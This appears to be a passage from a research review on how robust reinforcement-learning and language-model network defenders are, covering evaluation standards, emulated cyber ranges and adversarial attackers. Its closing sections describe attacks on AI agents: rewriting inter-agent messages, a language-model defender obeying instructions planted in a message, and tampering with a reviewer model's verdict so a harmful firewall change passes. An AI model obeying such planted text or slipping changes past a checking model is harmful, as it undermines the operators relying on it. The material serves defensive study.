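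ACDZero, which uses tree search, reports that 71% of its recovery actions were correct, compared with 61% for KEEP, but doesn't define "correct". Rice and colleagues found that 45.6% of KEEP's Restores were correct if the machine had to be compromised at the time, and 71.6% if an earlier alert about the machine was enough. The definition therefore changes KEEP's result by more than the reported difference between the two defenders.

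The Trident paper reports its methods better than most. It names its attackers, explains what its margins of error measure and discloses that it retrained KEEP. However, the training settings saved with the trained policy in its public repository differ from those in the paper.

The audit ends with a checklist of what every published CAGE 4 score should state:

1. The exact trained policy, identified by a digital fingerprint of the file, the version of the code, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy.
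2. How the policy selects its actions, the random seeds for both the environment and the policy, the number of episodes, and what the reported spread measures.
3. What was scored, by which rule and on which scenario. A figure for correct recoveries also needs a definition of "correct".
4. Which attacker the defender faced.
5. Whether action counts refer to orders given or actions carried out, how many Restores the defender ordered and completed, and whether the simulator charged for all of them.

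### What a sound robustness test would report

A study could meet every item on the checklist and still test its defender only against the standard red agent. The checklist makes scores comparable, but a study also needs strong attackers and measures of harm that don't depend on the scoring rules to support a claim of robustness.

The test should include a simple attacker designed to do as much damage as possible, such as Wrecker, and attackers trained against the defender in at least two ways. One learned attacker isn't enough, as HMARL4's misleadingly good score showed. The report should state how long each attacker trained, what it could see and change, and the defender's worst result against any of them. If the designers then improve the defender, they should train new attackers against the improved version. For teams that communicate, the test should also include attacks on the messages.

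Scores should be reported with counts of what happened on the network. The guidelines by Hicks and colleagues recommend reporting how often attackers reach machines, and which ones. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) show that such counts can miss compromises that are reversed within a time step. If two machines are already compromised and an intruder takes a third, which the defender restores in the same step, a count at the end of the step gives two. They propose recording the highest number at any point in the step, which is three in this example.

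By this measure, every group of defenders trained in the study using Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator, did worse when the turn order was random. Researchers should therefore include random turn order in their tests, because a real intruder won't wait for the defenders to act.

Averages can also hide the worst cases. In MiniCAGE, Bates and colleagues compared defenders trained with the standard reward to defenders rewarded only for keeping the intruder confined to the users' machines. The second group had fewer compromised machines on average (1.29 versus 1.41) but more in the worst 5% of cases (3.11 versus 2.02). An organisation that most fears a serious breach might prefer the defenders with the worse average, so a report needs both figures.

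The results should cover several copies of the defender, each trained from scratch with a different random seed. The three retrained versions of KEEP differed by 127 points against the standard agent alone, and nobody has measured how much they differ under Wrecker or Trident.

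## Evidence from emulated networks and from agents built on language models

Apart from one poisoning study by Han and colleagues, which used an emulated network, the attacks on network defenders described so far took place in simulators. Production use adds no further evidence. Rice and colleagues know of no learned response policy in production. They note that organisations already automate their responses with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known attack signature appears. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, report no operational use of agents trained in CybORG. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), a defender study, calls its test environment an "operational network", but the network is emulated and has no real attackers or users.

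### What emulation adds

A simulator represents each machine as a set of variables, so when a CybORG defender restores a machine, the program just changes those variables. An emulated network runs real operating systems and applications on virtual machines, so the defender has to send real commands, which can arrive late or fail. Attackers use real tools, and their activity leaves traces in real logs. CybORG can also run on virtual machines, but the CAGE challenges use only its simulation mode (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026, *COHORT*).

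Researchers call the difference between the training simulator and the real network the sim-to-real gap. Hicks and colleagues warn that agents may learn to rely on artefacts of a simulator and then behave unpredictably on a real network. For example, a defender may learn to rely on always moving before the attacker.

Alarms are another likely source of trouble. In the small office network, an alarm is a single bit with a known error rate. On an emulated network, someone has to decide which of thousands of log entries count as alarms, and ordinary users set off many of them.

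### Simulator-trained defenders in a cyber range

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on transfer. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained defenders for 2 million steps in a simulator, then tested them on 37 virtual machines in the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, an emulated network for security exercises. An automated attack tool called Lore attacked the network for two hours. Every 30 seconds the defender checked for new alerts and could respond by shutting down a machine or blocking its traffic to other parts of the network.

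The defender incurs a penalty for as long as a machine is controlled by Lore, shut down or cut off. Nyberg and colleagues compared two learned defenders with a rule that responds to every alert, no defence at all, and five people experienced in log analysis. One of the learned defenders had trained with 1% false alerts and 1% missed alerts. Lore takes the fastest path to a payroll server in its guided setting and chooses machines more randomly in its exploratory setting. The table gives average penalties with simulated users on the network.

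| Defender | Guided attack: total cost | Of which from defence | Exploratory attack: total cost | Of which from defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Rule | 9,525 | 8,046 | 12,157 | 10,107 |
| Learned | 13,205 | 11,770 | 14,270 | 12,456 |
| Learned with false and missed alerts | 5,812 | 4,157 | 8,597 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,956 | 815 | 2,875 | 1,069 |

The first learned defender contained the intruder well, but it took so many machines out of service that leaving the network undefended would have had a lower cost. Training the second defender with imperfect alerts cut the cost of the guided attack by more than half, which suggests that false alerts account for much of the gap between simulator and range. Simulated users were a major source of false alerts, and their presence raised the three automated defenders' costs under the guided attack by 80% to 109%. With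 users on the network, the defenders had an average 3.3% chance of a false alert at every check for each type of attack step they monitored, so even the second defender had trained with too few false alerts.

Under the guided attack, the better learned defender would be worth using only if the harm from the intrusion counted about 3.4 times as much. Under the exploratory attack, it beat no defence by 2,278 points, but its results varied widely, and with roughly eight episodes per condition that lead is only about 1.3 times the standard error. The human defenders did far better than either learned defender, though only two of them faced the exploratory attack.

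Nobody trained Lore to exploit these defenders, and the experiment gave it no access to the monitoring machines, so it could not tamper with the central logs. Even so, its exploratory attack accidentally provoked the defenders. Lore scanned users' machines that it could not capture, and the defenders could stop the resulting alerts only by blocking connections to healthy machines, which carried a penalty. A deliberate attacker could do this more often. The defenders also choose the same action whenever they see the same recorded events, which would make them easier to practise against.

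### Other work on transfer

Attack agents trained in a simulator may also work on a more realistic network. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, transferred trained attack agents between four platforms without retraining them. In one transfer, the agents' win rate fell from 60.5% to 45.2%, but they lost no performance when the environments matched closely. On emulated virtual machines, the transferred agents behaved much like agents trained for that setting (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.085, where 0 means identical behaviour).

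An intruder may therefore not need an exact copy of a network to practise on. But these figures measure general skill at attacking networks, and a trick that works against a particular defender might transfer less well.

*FOE-Dreamer* avoids the transfer problem by training the defender directly on an emulated network. Real software is slow, so the agent learns a model of the network and trains mostly inside that model. If an organisation trained a defender this way on its own network, an intruder already there could try to corrupt the training, as in the poisoning experiments.

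In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) designed a defender that can handle networks of different sizes without retraining. They tested it only in the CAGE 4 simulation. They propose moving next to an emulated network with a real intrusion detector, where the agent would at first only advise human operators.

### The UK defence research programme

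Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme ran for four years, until March 2025. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, led development of the defenders, and the defence company QinetiQ led their evaluation. According to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), the programme's partners were working to deploy a team of learned defenders on a replica of a Royal Navy ship's machinery control system. In initial field trials, another group connected a defender to a drone system and got the defender's responses to work. In May 2025, Frazer-Nash (2025) announced a "world-first demonstration" of autonomous cyber defence in a representative military industrial system.

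These announcements show that learned defenders can run on realistic equipment, but they don't measure how well the defenders withstand attack. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, from April 2025, describes a more systematic test. Developers trained several defenders in the PrimAITE simulator, and QinetiQ evaluated the best one against two types of simulated attacker in PalisAIDE, a virtual cyber range. The evaluators measured whether each group of network users could still achieve its objectives, both with and without an attack. They found gaps between the two environments and concluded that more varied training could make the defender more robust. QinetiQ gives no figures for the loss of performance.

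The programme did search for attacks on particular defenders, but in simulators. A poster by Frazer-Nash (2024) defines exploitability as how much the attacker gains by switching from its current tactics to the best ones it can find against a given defender. In CAGE 2, exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50, which the poster describes as "red unable to win".

The negative result of −12.50 is a reason for caution, because it means the search ended with tactics worse than the ones the attacker already had. An attacker can always keep its current tactics, so the gain from the true best response is never below zero. The search may have fallen short because the defender is strong, or because the search itself was weak, as it was for several learned attackers in the CAGE experiments. In PrimAITE, exploitability fell by 81% but stayed above zero.

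Other projects studied attacks on machine-learning systems more generally. Intellium AI built a filter to remove hostile changes from the data entering an intrusion detector, and the Alan Turing Institute worked on backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents. The newsletter also announced the programme's first red-teaming exercise with human attackers, against a defender in an emulated environment. Human attackers could adapt to the defender, which Lore was not set up to do.

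### COHORT and the replayed attack

COHORT uses language models to protect a network against an attack that has already happened. One model proposes a change (such as a new firewall rule), a second turns it into commands for the devices, and a third checks the commands. The framework then replays the original attack on an emulated network that runs the manufacturers' own firewall, router and switch software.

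Frydman and colleagues tested four scripted attacks on networks of three sizes, using GPT-5.4 mini for every role. A change succeeded if the attack completed a smaller share of its steps and the compromised machine could still reach one internal machine and one website.

| Design | Successful changes | Changes that preserved connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| One model doing all the work | 10.7% | 92.0% |
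| Separate roles, no revision after criticism | 38.6% | 94.3% |
| Separate roles with revision | 46.7% | 88.0% |

Dividing the work clearly helped, but success was defined loosely. A change that reduced an attack from eight completed steps out of ten to seven would count as a success, even if the attacker still stole the data. When the researchers combined successful changes, the reduction in attack steps levelled off at 52% by the fourth change.

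The attacker also repeats the same steps whatever the defender does. Frydman and colleagues chose this so that any difference in the outcome would come from the change, and they explicitly exclude adaptive attackers. In one common failure, the models disabled a particular program but left equivalent ones available. An adaptive attacker would look for such alternatives, so the 46.7% success rate would probably fall.

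The study excludes attacks on COHORT itself. None of these emulated tests therefore measured an attack on the defender's own observations, messages or decision-making.

### Language-model defenders in CAGE 4

Castro and colleagues tested whether language models could replace learned defenders in CAGE 4. At each step, a program translated a defender's observations into text, and the model replied with an action and a reason. The prompt described a real network and omitted the scoring rules.

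Across several scripted attackers, a team made up entirely of GPT-4o-mini agents scored −2,547 on average, while a team of learned defenders based on KEEP scored −493. The language-model team was about 104 times slower. Each test covered only two episodes, but the gap is too large to be chance. Against an attacker that concentrates on disrupting services, the language models did worse than having no defenders.

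The results partly reflect how the test was set up. The learned defenders had trained on the CAGE 4 reward, while the language models had no information about what that reward penalised. Castro and colleagues' prompt also did not mention the option to wait, so the models may have issued many orders while a previous action was still running. The simulator discards such orders. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

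In a mixed team, one language-model defender protected the headquarters and four learned defenders protected the other zones. OpenAI's o3-mini did best as the headquarters defender. It read its teammates' 8-bit reports without training on them. When they warned of a compromise, it sometimes removed processes or blocked traffic. It also made mistakes, such as attributing one teammate's message to another.

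These responses suggest that false warnings could trigger unnecessary blocking. Castro and colleagues didn't alter any messages, so they didn't measure how often this would happen. Because the agents misread genuine messages, researchers also need to test a language-model team without an attack as a baseline, or they could mistake the model's own errors for the effects of an attack.

### Combining a language model with a learned attacker

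In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) used a language model on the attacking side in simulated tests of H-MARL Expert, one of the learned CAGE 4 defenders in the audit. They didn't test the commercial incident-response automation products that the title refers to, so the result doesn't show how vulnerable those products are. Frydman and colleagues note that even AI-assisted products work within a fixed set of playbooks.

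The language model sets a goal, with a target and a level of risk, every 20 steps or sooner if an action fails. A controller trained by reinforcement learning chooses an action at every step. It earns rewards for progress through the stages of an intrusion and for following the model's plan. The controller trains for at least 20,000 episodes, while the language model stays unchanged. The table shows the share of 200 test episodes in which the attacker compromised at least one machine beyond its starting point.

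| Language model | Alone | With a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1% | 100% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, specialised in security | 6.5% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B, the best model alone | 30% | Not tested |
| None | – | 0% |

The combination was far more effective than either part alone, but the controller without a language model is a weak comparison because it learned to repeat a single reconnaissance action. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune its reward. In the Trident study, a conventional learned attacker did substantial damage to the same type of defender, so reinforcement learning alone can achieve more than 0%.

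The 100% figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because one compromised machine counts as a success, and the definition does not exclude machines in the contractor network, which has no defender. Shaikh and colleagues don't report the defenders' scores, so their attacker can't be compared directly with Trident or Wrecker.

### When the messages are text

The defenders in CAGE 4 exchange single bytes, but teams of language models usually exchange text, as those in COHORT do. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can mislead such a team by intercepting and rewriting messages, without taking over any of its members. The attacker uses its own language model to write the false messages. The study did not test teams that defend networks.

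Several findings about numerical messages should also hold for text. Signatures have the same limits, a receiver can't check what only the sender saw, and attackers can still practise against a fixed model in advance.

AME's voting method could also work for language-model agents, because it doesn't depend on what the messages contain. A CAGE 4 defender would have to run its language model once for each of its four incoming messages, quadrupling the computation for an already slow defender. The guarantee would also fail if text from earlier messages stayed in the model's memory, since one false message could then affect all later votes. Castro and colleagues' defenders avoid this problem because each prompt contains only the current observations.

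Other findings do not carry over to language-model agents. A limit on the numerical size of a change means little for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse a report. The losses measured in traffic and predator-prey games do not show how much a language-model team would lose. Filters such as the Gaussian-process method would need a new way to judge whether two written reports are consistent.

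Communicating in text also adds a danger that the numerical experiments did not cover. A learned defender treats a message as one more input to its policy, but a language model may follow an instruction contained in a message, even if its only job was to read a report. But people can read text, so an auditor is more likely to notice a suspicious message if it is written in text than if it is a learned vector.

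A team can also check the result of a message instead of the message itself. If an attacker changed the reviewing model's verdict in COHORT to approve a useless firewall rule, replaying the attack would show that the rule had no effect. But if the attacker added a command that opened a new way into the network, the change could still pass, because COHORT replays only the original attack and checks only two connections.
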